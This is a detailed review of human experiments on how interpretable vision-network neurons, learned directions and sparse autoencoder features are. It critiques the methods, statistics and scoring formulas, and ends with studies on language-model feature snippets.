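Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026), in *AutoPsych*, propose a test in which the task is to find the odd one out instead of predicting activations. As in the earlier work, a similarity measure such as DreamSim or LPIPS replaces the participants. A unit does well if the inputs that activate it most look consistent with one another. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a precedent from research on text, the word intrusion task that Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009. In that task, people look for the word that doesn't belong among the words of a topic.

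A high score on such a test shows that a unit's top inputs resemble each other, but not that other inputs of the same sort would activate the unit. A dictionary with a thousand near-identical detectors for blue would also score well. Issa and colleagues address this redundancy with another test, which estimates how many distinct concepts a set of units covers. Neither test needs written descriptions, and the researchers expect both to work for text and brain recordings as well as images. They presented the method as a conference poster in May 2026, and the abstract gives no figures on how well the new scores agree with human answers.

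## Single neurons compared with learned directions

Most of the experiments have asked people about single channels. If a channel responds to both cats and the fronts of cars, a better display can show both, but they will still have nothing in common. Some of people's mistakes may therefore come from the choice of unit rather than from the images. Klindt and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks contain directions that are easier to interpret than their neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this idea with the two-photograph task of Borowski and colleagues. Participants who saw images for learned directions did better than those who saw images for neurons, though the gain was smaller than the usual gain from replacing synthetic images with photographs.

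### Finding a direction for each neuron

The researchers began with 80 units of ResNet50 that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had studied. Their method needs non-negative activations, so they replaced units in convolutional layers with the same channel at a slightly later step, just before the network sets negative values to zero. They call each channel a neuron. They also picked 80 neurons at random from VGG16, an older convolutional classifier. The neurons came from 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 layers of VGG16.

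To find directions, they used non-negative matrix factorization. It starts from a table A with one row for each photograph and one column for each neuron in the layer, and approximates it as a product:

A ≈ Z Dᵀ, with no negative numbers in Z or D

Each column of D is a direction, which is a fixed mixture of neurons. Each row of Z lists how much of each direction a photograph contains. The method searches for the Z and D that minimize the squared error of the approximation.

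Here is a made-up layer with three neurons:

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Car | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cat in front of a car | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) reproduce this table exactly. The cat photograph contains 4 of the first direction, the car photograph contains 4 of the second, and the last photograph contains 4 of the first and 2 of the second. Sorting photographs by neuron 1 mixes cats and cars, but sorting them by the first direction puts only cats at the top.

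Colin and colleagues preferred this method to a sparse autoencoder because a sparse autoencoder's results depend more on the training settings, and because it can learn directions with negative entries, which these activations can never point in.

The researchers learned ten directions to go with each neuron and tested the one that was active most often. A randomly chosen direction might have contained only leftover noise. Choosing the direction that matters most to the network's decisions would have made the comparison unfair, because the neurons had not been chosen for their importance.

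This is a sensible compromise, but it still somewhat favors the directions. The experiment compares a typical neuron with a leading direction, so it doesn't show how easy a typical direction is to predict. A researcher who browses a dictionary will also come across the other nine directions, including the noisy ones.

### What people scored

Each participant saw only neurons or only directions. They completed nine practice trials, then 40 trials with the full display of Borowski and colleagues, in which they had to pick the query image that shared a visual pattern with the strongly activating images. For a neuron, the researchers drew those images from the 150 photographs in ImageNet's validation set that activated it most. In the first experiment, they drew the minimally activating images from the 20 that activated it least.

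The three experiments together had 481 participants and 16,835 responses, exactly 35 per person, so 5 of the 40 trials were apparently attention checks. The researchers analysed the answers of 133, 130 and 129 people in the three experiments. This gave a little under 30 answers per unit, about as many as Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected.

Experiments I and II both used ResNet50. Experiment II added a control for the kinds of object in the photographs. The accuracies below come from the first version of the paper, published in 2024, which analysed 138 and 133 people:

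| Experiment | Neurons | Directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, no control | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% | 4.7 points |
| II, similar objects on both sides | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% | 8.9 points |

On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy, participants scored 0.58 for single neurons and 0.67 for learned directions in Experiment I, and 0.52 and 0.70, respectively, in Experiment II.

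The researchers also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between units. In Experiment I, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times as high for directions as for single neurons (95 percent interval from barely above 1 to 2.5, p = 0.04), which is weak evidence on its own. In Experiment II, the odds were about 2.5 times as high (p < 0.001), which is much stronger evidence.

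Experiment III in the final version repeated the comparison on VGG16, and directions again did better. The 2024 version had a different third experiment, which combined photographs with synthetic images. Accuracy in that experiment was 74.1 percent for neurons and 80.0 percent for directions (p = 0.01), both lower than in Experiment I. Different people took part, so the synthetic images may not explain the lower accuracy, but there is no sign that they helped.

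In the 2024 regression, the advantage of directions grew in deeper layers because people's accuracy with directions rose while their accuracy with neurons stayed almost level. The two trends differed significantly in both Experiment I (p = 0.03) and Experiment II (p < 0.001). This fits the idea that superposition is more common in later layers.

Choosing a better unit helps, but other difficulties remain. The gap between photographs and synthetic images was 10 to 19 points in the experiments on InceptionV1, larger than the gap between neurons and directions here. Colin and colleagues also took their queries from the extremes of each unit's range. Accuracy for neurons falls sharply with less extreme queries, and it might fall for directions too. In the toy layer, a photograph that weakly activates the cat direction might show a fox or a fur coat, which nobody would expect from the nine cats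 on the screen.

### Sorting the photographs by class

Participants can sometimes solve a trial just by recognizing the type of object. If a neuron responds to fish scales and its minimally activating images show dogs, people can pick the fish without noticing the scales.

Colin and colleagues give an example from Experiment I in which the minimally activating images show that the neuron is not a monkey detector. It is hard to describe what the strongly activating images have in common, but participants could answer correctly by ruling out the monkey.

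This shortcut could have produced the whole advantage of directions. If a direction responds more selectively to photographs of one class than a neuron does, people will find it easier to sort the queries by class, whether or not they understand the direction any better.

For Experiment II, the researchers therefore tried to match the classes of the strongly and weakly activating images. They noted the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating images, then looked for ten photographs with the same mix of labels among the 400 that activated the unit least. Ten were enough for nine references and the wrong query. If they couldn't find ten, they replaced each label with a broader one from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and searched again. They did this up to three times, so a beagle would count first as a beagle, then as a hound, then a hunting dog and finally a dog.

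An exact match must have been hard to find. The validation set has 50 photographs of each class, so if the 400 photographs were a random sample of all 50,000, they would contain on average

50 × 400 / 50,000 = 0.4

photographs of any one class. For a unit that responds to fish, even fewer of the 400 would show fish. Many trials must therefore have used the broader labels, which leave part of the shortcut in place. With "dog" as the common label, a participant could see nine beagles on one side and nine poodles on the other and still sort the queries by breed. The researchers looked through the trials themselves and concluded that the control had succeeded only in part.

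Accuracy with directions was slightly higher with this partial control (85.1 percent) than without it (83.5 percent), so the part of the shortcut that the control removed cannot explain why people did better with directions.

The control made the most visible difference in the last of ResNet50's four main stages, where accuracy for neurons dropped sharply. This is expected, because neurons near the output tend to respond to things found in only a few classes, and people's earlier success with these neurons may have depended heavily on recognizing the class. However, the advantage of directions was not significantly larger in Experiment II than in Experiment I (p = 0.13). That test covers all the layers together, so it could easily miss an effect confined to the last stage. Besides controlling the classes shown, Experiment II also drew the minimally activating images from the bottom 400 photographs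 rather than the bottom 20.

### How neurons can hide a difference between networks

People did better with ResNet50 than with VGG16 when they judged directions, but their performance did not clearly differ between the two networks when they judged neurons. Which network seems easier to understand therefore depends on whether the experiment tests neurons or directions.

Superposition would explain this. Suppose that people could predict the patterns in one network 90 percent of the time if they saw each pattern separately, but that its neurons mix the patterns together, so accuracy for neurons is only 78 percent. A second network has vaguer patterns, which people can predict 80 percent of the time, but it mostly keeps each pattern in its own neuron and loses only 2 points. An experiment on neurons would then give both networks 78 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

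To check whether ResNet50 really spreads its patterns over more neurons, the researchers measured how closely each direction d lines up with a single neuron. For a layer with p neurons, the measure is

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries and ‖d‖₂ is its ordinary length. In a layer of four neurons, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) uses only one neuron and scores 1. The direction (1, 1, 1, 1) uses all four equally and scores 0, and (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59. ResNet50's directions scored lower on average than VGG16's, so its patterns are more spread out.

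A pattern can be spread across several neurons without sharing any of them with another pattern. If one pattern activates neurons 1 and 2 and another activates neurons 3 and 4, both directions score 0.59, yet each neuron responds to only one pattern. Strict superposition also requires more patterns than neurons, and a dictionary of ten directions cannot establish that in a layer with hundreds of neurons. Colin and colleagues wrote in a March 2026 preprint that ResNet50 shows greater superposition. In the published abstract, they say more cautiously that its representations are more distributed and "potentially more superposed."

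Work on AlexNet, an early image classifier, also suggests a reason besides superposition to prefer directions. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey et al. (2025) found that people could interpret principal components significantly better than neurons. Principal components are the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. A layer has no more of them than neurons, so they can't separate a larger number of patterns, but they can still help when a pattern is spread over several neurons.

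The evidence for the reversal also comes from only two networks. Different people judged each one in separate experiments, and the neurons came from different types of layer. The reversal is a good reason to distrust rankings based on neurons alone, including the comparison of nine networks by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, but we can't tell from it how those nine would rank if people judged directions. Larger networks may or may not have clearer patterns than their neurons suggest.

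### Judging the features of a sparse autoencoder

These experiments used dictionaries of only ten directions, whereas language-model researchers usually train sparse autoencoders with thousands of features. The closest comparison in vision is *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025), which studied CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. Participants judged whether a feature's images belong together, but did not predict what would activate it.

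Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two grids of 16 photographs and answered the question "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same ..." Each grid showed the photographs that most strongly activated one unit, either an original CLIP neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs of grids, and the majority decided. Seventy-one people took part, and half of them gave 24 answers or fewer.

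The purpose was to check a score that measures whether the images that activate a unit resemble one another. To calculate it, a separate vision model first measures the similarity s of every pair of photographs n and m. The unit's activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then determine how much each pair counts:

score = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

(The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead. A feature that is inactive on nearly all photographs would then score close to 0 however similar its images were, yet some features in the paper score 1.00. The researchers also describe the score as a weighted average, so the sum of the weights must be the real divisor.)

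People chose the higher-scoring unit's grid as the more coherent one in 79 percent of cases, where guessing would give 50. When the two scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was only 56 percent, barely better than guessing. Agreement rose as the difference grew, and for the largest differences, between 0.8 and 0.9, it was 93.5 percent according to the main text and 100 percent according to the appendix.

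In CLIP's last layer, the original neurons score 0.01 on average, while the sparse autoencoders' features average between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on the autoencoder's type and size. About 90 percent of features score higher than the neurons even when the autoencoder has no more features than the layer has neurons. Pach and colleagues conclude that sparsity itself, not just the larger number of units, helps separate concepts.

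The way the score is calculated probably explains part of this gap. CLIP's neurons take positive and negative values, and the rescaling sets only the lowest activation to 0, so an ordinary photograph still gets a middling weight. Suppose 50 of 50,000 photographs activate a neuron at the maximum and the rest have a weight of 0.5. Even if all 50 showed parrots, the pairs among them would make up only about one part in 250,000 of the total weight, so the score would be practically the same as the average similarity between two random photographs. A sparse feature avoids this because it is exactly zero on most images.

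The reported numbers fit this explanation. The neurons' scores in the last layer are almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. When the researchers measured similarity with a different vision model, the neurons' average rose from 0.01 to 0.48, while the features' averages rose to between 0.54 and 0.62. The neurons' top images may still be less coherent than the features', but this score can't show by how much. The participants' choices could show this, since participants saw only the top 16 photographs, but Pach and colleagues sort those choices by the difference in score and don't report how often people preferred a feature to a neuron.

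Autoencoders with more coherent features also captured less of the layer's activity. When an autoencoder could use about one feature per image, the average coherence score was 0.37, but the features accounted for only 31 percent of the variance in the layer's activations. With 50 features per image, they accounted for 75 percent, and the average score fell to 0.07. A dictionary can therefore look easier to understand simply because it leaves out more of what the layer contains.

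### Coherent images and understanding

Colin and colleagues also measure visual coherence, although their participants have to match a new image to the references as well. In the 2024 version, they called their score "a loose proxy" for interpretability and noted that people usually need practice with feedback to learn a complex visual pattern. In the final version, they use the word "interpretability" but define it as visual coherence. A person may put an image in the right group without being able to explain what the images in that group have in common.

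Coherence is still useful to measure when comparing neurons with directions, because representing cats and cars separately removes an obstacle to prediction. But coherent images don't show which of their shared properties activates the unit.

The way matrix factorization works may also make coherent images likely. It finds groups of neurons that tend to be active together, so photographs that strongly activate the same direction have similar activations in that layer. In later layers, such photographs often show similar things. People could therefore find a direction coherent even if the rest of the network makes no particular use of it.

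Colin and colleagues anticipated this worry and checked whether the units matter to the network's decisions. They measured each unit's importance by multiplying its activation by the rate at which a class score changes with that activation. A unit with an activation of 3 and a rate of 0.2 has an importance of 0.6, while an equally active unit with no effect on the class score has an importance of 0. The 2024 version of their paper reported that the network relied significantly more on the directions than on the neurons, except in the earliest of ResNet50's four stages. The final version concludes more modestly that the directions are at least as relevant as the neurons.

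Pach and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They attached their autoencoder to the vision part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and found a feature whose top photographs show pencils. They then gave LLaVA a blank white image, asked for a love poem, and raised the feature's activation. As the activation increased, the poem turned to the properties of pencils and finally to pencils alone, so the top photographs had correctly indicated the feature's effect. In a broader test, they raised 1,000 features one at a time and asked LLaVA to describe the white image in one word. The average similarity between that word and the feature's top photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.26. For comparison, the average similarity between a photograph and a class name is 0.28 for the photograph's own class and 0.19 for a random one.

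These checks measure how a unit affects the network's output, not whether people understand what activates it. Members of Colin's team have since tested this understanding in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, with new tasks in which participants predict where in an unfamiliar image a feature will activate.

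## Choosing by elimination, and tasks that prevent it

People can solve the two-photograph task by elimination, rejecting the query photograph that resembles the minimally activating references. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and their colleagues measured how well people can do by elimination alone, then replaced the task with two that have no wrong photograph to eliminate.

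### Above chance without useful examples

The researchers ran their control experiment on two of the networks that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had compared, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the minimally activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, at about rank 25,000 of 50,000. These photographs contain little or no information about what activates the unit, so people would be right half the time if the task measured only their understanding of the unit.

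They did better than that on both networks. On ResNet-50, 62 people were right in 60.0 percent of 2,480 trials (95 percent interval 58.1 to 62.0). On ViT-B/32, 46 people were right in 53.6 percent of 1,840 trials (51.3 to 55.9). These intervals treat every trial as independent, but answers from the same person or about the same unit tend to be similar, so the true intervals are probably wider. This matters most for ViT-B/32, whose score is close to 50 percent.

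Elimination may help more than these scores suggest. A participant may see a false pattern in the nine middling photographs and follow it, whereas someone who knew those photographs were useless would look only at the others. Elimination may also help less than the scores suggest, because participants might get some answers right from the query photographs alone. Borowski and colleagues found that people scored close to chance on InceptionV1 without any references, but nobody has reported the same check for these two networks.

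The control also doesn't explain why elimination works better on ResNet-50. ResNet-50's minimally activating photographs may look more alike. Software that predicts human answers from image similarity could test this for whole networks, since it accepts any set of reference images.

### Correcting for elimination

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had measured 83 percent accuracy for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* subtracts the control scores from these and concludes that the order reverses:

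| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the usual references | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with middle-rank references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 0.575 | 0.569 |

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* prints 27 instead of 26.4. Its first version gave the control score for ViT-B/32 as 53 percent, and 80 − 53 is 27, so the figure is probably left over from that version. The order is the same with either figure.

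The choice of correction matters more. Subtraction ignores the fact that a network with a higher baseline has less room for improvement. The correction for guessing that turns 50 percent into 0 and 100 percent into 1 takes this into account, and it works for other baselines too. With accuracy a and baseline b, it is

(a − b) / (1 − b)

For ResNet-50 this gives (0.83 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.575, and for ViT-B/32 it gives 0.569. The two networks score almost the same on this measure, which is not in the paper.

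Chance could also explain either ranking. If accuracy varies between units with a standard deviation of 15 points, as it did in an earlier pilot, an average over 84 units has a standard error of about 1.6 points. With the uncertainty of the two control scores included, ViT-B/32's 3.4-point lead after subtraction has a standard error of nearly 3 points. ResNet-50's original 3-point lead was no more certain.

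So the control doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 has the more understandable units. It shows that two networks can differ by 6 points for reasons that have little to do with understanding, and most of the differences in the comparison of nine networks are smaller than that. The other seven networks have no such baseline, so their order is uncertain too. The comparison of neurons with learned directions is also uncertain, because those participants also saw minimally activating images and nobody has checked whether elimination is equally easy for neurons and directions.

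### The advantage of natural images

Elimination could have favoured natural references over synthetic ones. The wrong query and the minimally activating natural references are all photographs from the bottom of the unit's range. A participant who sees nine photographs of corn will recognize a tenth photograph of corn more easily than a participant who sees nine synthetic images that vaguely resemble corn.

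But this can't be the whole explanation, because participants also did better with natural references in the two displays from Borowski and colleagues that had no minimally activating images to use for elimination.

Elimination may still have widened the gap. The gap grew from 9 points with a single strongly activating image to 19 with nine strongly and nine minimally activating images, though the extra strongly activating images may also have contributed. Running the middle-rank control with natural and then with synthetic minimally activating images would show how much each type helps people eliminate the wrong answer.

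### Pointing and describing

In the first new task, localizability, participants see one new photograph and click where they expect the feature to appear. In the second, semanticity, they describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. In the instructions, the researchers warn that the pattern need not be part of the main object.

Participants in both tasks see the same explanation, which consists of a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph. A method called RISE makes the heatmaps by hiding random parts of a photograph many times and recording the activation each time. A region gets a high value if the activation tends to be high when that region is visible. The heatmap estimates which parts of the photograph the activation depends on. These parts can differ from where the activation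 peaks, as they did for the "Despair" feature that depended on spilled pills.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of six vision transformers and tested the autoencoders' features. At each image patch, the autoencoder keeps only the 38 most active features and sets the rest to zero. Each autoencoder has 7,680 features, or 3,840 for the smallest transformer.

Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled photographs (supervised training). The other four are foundation models, which are trained on large collections of images so that they can be used for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. All four are the same size as ViT-B.

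To compare features that do similar jobs, the researchers used the same 559 photographs for every model, one from each of 559 broad ImageNet classes. They trained a simple classifier on top of each model and found the three features that contributed most to its prediction for each photograph. This gives

559 × 3 = 1,677 trials per model

Some features came up for several photographs, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. The researchers left out features active on more than 10 percent of patches.

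They tested many features a few times each because a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons suggested that this gives a steadier average for a model than testing fewer features more often. As a result, most features receive only one or two clicks, which is enough to compare models but not to tell which individual features are easy.

About 440 people took part through Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies. The researchers analysed answers from the 377 who passed at least four of six practice trials and all four attention checks, and who finished in a normal time. Of these, 228 did the clicking task, and the other 149 wrote 4,470 descriptions.

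### How a click becomes a score

To score a click, the researchers first smooth the heatmap of the new photograph. They then find the share p of pixels whose value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel. They do the same for the average value of the whole heatmap, which gives a second share, m. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose the average value is at the 60th percentile and the participant clicks on a pixel at the 90th. The score is

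0.5 + 0.5 · (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.875

A click at the 30th percentile scores 0.5 · 0.3/0.6 = 0.25, and one on a pixel with the average value scores 0.5.

The paper calls 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks don't generally average 0.5. If every pixel is equally likely, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average score works out as

0.75 − m/2

In the example this is 0.45. If a feature depends on one small spot, a few very high values pull the average up, perhaps to the 90th percentile, and random clicks then average only 0.30. Random clicks average 0.5 only when m is 0.5. The first version of the paper stated that random clicks score 0.5 in expectation, but the revised version omits that sentence. The formula therefore makes high scores somewhat harder to reach for features that depend on a small spot, so it can't explain why they did well.

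The larger gap in the design is that no group clicked without seeing an explanation. People don't click at random, and because the features were important for classifying the photograph, many of them probably depend on its main object. Someone who ignores the explanation and clicks on the middle of that object, such as a dog, could do quite well. In the pilot for MACO, people who saw no references were right 83 percent of the time for much the same reason. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* argues that participants must rely on real understanding because there is no wrong photograph to rule out, but ruling out the background may work nearly as well.

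Each description gets two scores. One is plausibility, the average cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the description and its vectors for nine small crops, each cut from a strongly activating photograph around the peak of its heatmap. In practice, this score ranges from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with the wrong feature average 0.19. Using crops favors more specific descriptions. In the researchers' example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" apparently score the same against whole photographs, but the longer description scores higher against the crops (0.29 compared with 0.26).

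The other score, agreement, uses a language model that compares sentences to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. Neither score measures whether a description would let anyone predict the feature's activation. For example, two people who both write "dog" would get a perfect agreement score even if the feature responds only to wet noses.

### Results for six models

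The table gives the median for each model. Click scores are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

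ViT-B did better than all four foundation models of its size on clicks, plausibility and agreement. The smaller ViT-S also did better than them, but it led CLIP and DINOv3 by less than a point on clicks. The first version of the paper concluded that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised ones, and the revision limits this claim to supervised models of the same size.

The click scores depend on treating the heatmaps as the truth. To test this, the researchers scored the same clicks again with heatmaps from a different method, HSIC. The two methods mostly agree on where a feature's peak is, but every model scored lower, and the gaps changed:

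| Model | Clicks scored with RISE | Clicks scored with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

ViT-B is still first, but its lead over DINOv3 falls from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S drops below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.71, which is not significant for six models. The paper presents this as support for the broad order. The results do support the low positions of DINOv2 and SigLIP, but the lead of supervised models over the best foundation models depends heavily on the choice of heatmap.

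The descriptions are stronger evidence for ViT-B's lead. When the researchers replaced CLIP with each of six other models to score plausibility, ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models every time. SigLIP's features came last even when SigLIP did the scoring, so a model doesn't seem to give higher scores to descriptions of its own features.

The test may still favour supervised models, because its dictionaries, photographs and measure of feature importance all come from ImageNet and its classes. A supervised model's last layer has to separate labelled categories, so its features there are likely to match things that people can name in such photographs. Foundation models have to support many other tasks, and their features might look better in a test built around one of those.

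The experiment also can't show which part of the explanation helped, because everyone saw the photographs, the synthetic image and the heatmaps together. In Zimmermann and colleagues' covering task, participants did no better with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images than with either kind alone, but they had no heatmaps. A heatmap shows people where to look if it has one bright spot, but helps little if it is bright all over. Some models may therefore have done better because their heatmaps were more useful, and their lead might shrink if people saw only photographs.

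### Confident descriptions

People's confidence correlated only weakly with the quality of their descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement, apparently across individual features. The mismatch was clearest for DINOv2. People were more confident about its features than about any other model's, yet it ranked last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. The researchers note that earlier work had treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations.

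Confidence was more informative in the comparison of nine networks, where people who saw natural exemplars were right more often when they felt sure. They only had to choose between two very different photographs. When people have to name the pattern, nine similar photographs can suggest an obvious answer that is wrong or too broad, and nothing on the screen contradicts it.

This is a problem for any researcher who browses features and keeps the ones that seem clear. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, argue that whether people can understand a model "can only be measured, not inferred". They want independent evaluators to do the measuring, because experts may only confirm what they already expect.

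### What the easier models have in common

Models did better when their features depended on small regions of the image. The researchers measured this by applying the sparsity formula from their work on learned directions to the pixels of each heatmap. A single bright pixel scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0. Across the six models, a model's average score correlated at 0.91 with clicks, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

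This makes sense for clicks, since a small region gives people something definite to point at. The plausibility scores use small crops, which miss much of what a widespread feature depends on, but scores based on whole photographs put the models in nearly the same order. The crops therefore don't explain why the plausibility scores favour features confined to a small region.

The finding seems to conflict with that of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, who found no reliable relation between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people did on it. However, they compared individual units and used a task in which location hardly matters, while *Capability ≠ Interpretability* compares only the averages of six models. Its researchers have data on nearly 6,000 features, so they could check whether the more concentrated features within a single model are also easier for people. Such a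 relation would be much stronger evidence.

The other property associated with higher scores was agreement with people about broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, by Colin, Oliver and Serre, compares the same click data with each model's agreement with human judgements. On broad similarity, the models matched people's choice of the odd one out of three images in 41 to 51 percent of cases, where guessing gives 33. This agreement had a correlation of 0.84 with the click data. For fine distinctions, such as those between similar-looking pictures, the correlation was −0.41 and not significant.

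These correlations need caution. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* calls them rank correlations, but the values match ordinary correlations calculated from the published averages. The actual rank correlation between broad similarity and clicks is only 0.77, which is not significant with six models (p is about 0.1). The paper also reports that broad similarity has a correlation of 0.85 with both plausibility and agreement. Calculated from the published averages, the correlation is 0.85 for plausibility but about 0.58 for agreement, so the reported figure for agreement is probably a copying error.

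The researchers also tested about eleven properties against three measures, which makes more than 30 correlations, so one or two would be expected to reach significance by chance. They acknowledge that six models are too few to separate properties that occur together. Concentrated features and broad agreement with people may well be two such properties.

The same objection applies to the claim that performance is unrelated to interpretability. The models that were better at dividing a scene into labelled regions tended to score lower on all three measures. As with ImageNet accuracy, the correlations are negative but not significant (−0.54, −0.77 and −0.69).

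The quality of the dictionaries may also explain the differences. The autoencoders account for about 72 percent of the variance in the activations of the two supervised models and 73 percent for CLIP, but 80 percent for DINOv2, 82 for DINOv3 and 90 for SigLIP. These figures give a correlation of −0.95 between variance explained and plausibility, and −0.76 between variance explained and clicks. Pach and colleagues also found that dictionaries that leave more variance unexplained contain more coherent features.

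The researchers reject this explanation, partly because the dictionaries of ViT-S and ViT-B are equally good, yet their click scores differ by 5.7 points. Something else must therefore also matter, but dictionary quality could still contribute to the difference between supervised and foundation models. Comparing dictionaries that explain the same share of the variance would help settle this.

As another check, the researchers trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start and found that between 50 and 84 percent of the original features had a close counterpart in it. Counting only those features changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points and left both supervised models ahead.

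### Training a model on human judgements

Comparing models that differ in many ways can't show what makes features easier to understand. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, come closer by comparing DINOv2 with a version of the same model after further training on human judgements. The judgements come from NIGHTS, a dataset in which people compared images in sets of three. Using the clicking task, the researchers analysed the answers of 119 people:

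| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with NIGHTS | Median click score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 78.1 |
| DINOv2 after training on NIGHTS | 77.0% | 95.5% | 86.8 |

The further training raised the click score by more than 15 points, to about the level of the supervised ViT-B. The score differed significantly from those of both untrained models, but DINOv2 and DINOv3 did not differ significantly from each other. The features also came to depend on smaller regions and less on the rest of the scene, and their synthetic images looked less rich.

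Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 7 points, and Colin and colleagues suggest that the loss of context may be the reason. The model may have become easier to understand partly because its features contain less information. Here the gain in interpretability came with a loss in performance, although the comparison of six models showed no clear trade-off.

NIGHTS contains the fine kind of judgement, and among the six models, those that agreed more with such judgements did not score higher. This is compatible with the trained model's result, because the six models agreed with NIGHTS in 83.5 to 87.8 percent of cases, a range too narrow to reveal much, while the trained model agreed in 95.5 percent. Training on NIGHTS could also have helped indirectly by making the features more concentrated.

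Only one model was trained on human judgements, and no version of DINOv2 received the same amount of further training on something unrelated to them. Comparing the model with such a version would show whether the judgements themselves made the features easier to find. Training another version on judgements of broad similarity would test the correlation of 0.84 directly.

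## How well people understand language-model features from text examples

A dashboard for a language-model feature usually shows snippets of text that activate the feature, with the activating words highlighted. Reading these snippets is much like looking at nine strongly activating photographs in an image experiment, but far fewer experiments have tested what people learn from text. Two recent studies asked people to distinguish texts that activate a feature from texts that don't. People did better than chance, but how much better varied greatly with the feature and the explanation. In most other studies, people only rated snippets or described what the snippets had in common, which doesn't show whether they could predict the feature's activation on another text.

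### Finding the text that doesn't belong

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose tested themselves on features from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. In each trial, they saw five text snippets, each 32 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Four activated the same feature, and they had to find the fifth, the intruder, which activated some other feature but not that one. Random guessing would find the intruder 20 percent of the time.

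Highlighting marked the tokens on which the feature was active. The intruder had about as many highlighted tokens as the other examples, but these were chosen at random, so that a lack of highlighting wouldn't reveal the answer.

People found the intruder 65 percent of the time across 56 features, most of which had 10 to 20 trials. Their score was 0.56 after rescaling to correct for guessing.

A third of the features scored above 80 percent. About one in seven scored below 30 percent, which means their examples had hardly anything recognizable in common.

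For each set of four activating snippets, the software picked a tenth of the feature's activation range at random and took all four from it. The 65 percent accuracy therefore covers weak activations as well as strong ones. Accuracy was 78 percent for the strongest activations, so it must have been below 65 percent for the rest.

This decline looks gentler than the one Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found with photographs, but their participants always saw the most extreme photographs as references, even when the query photographs were less extreme. Paulo and Belrose compared weak examples with other weak examples. A reader whose dashboard shows only the top examples faces the same harder task as the vision participants.

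Snippets that activate a feature strongly also seem to differ in content from those that activate it weakly. In one variant of the task, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five snippets that all activated the feature, four from one tenth of the activation range and one from another. If each feature responded to a single thing that is either present or absent, the model could only guess, and would be right 20 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was right 51 percent of the time when four snippets came from the top tenth and one from the bottom.

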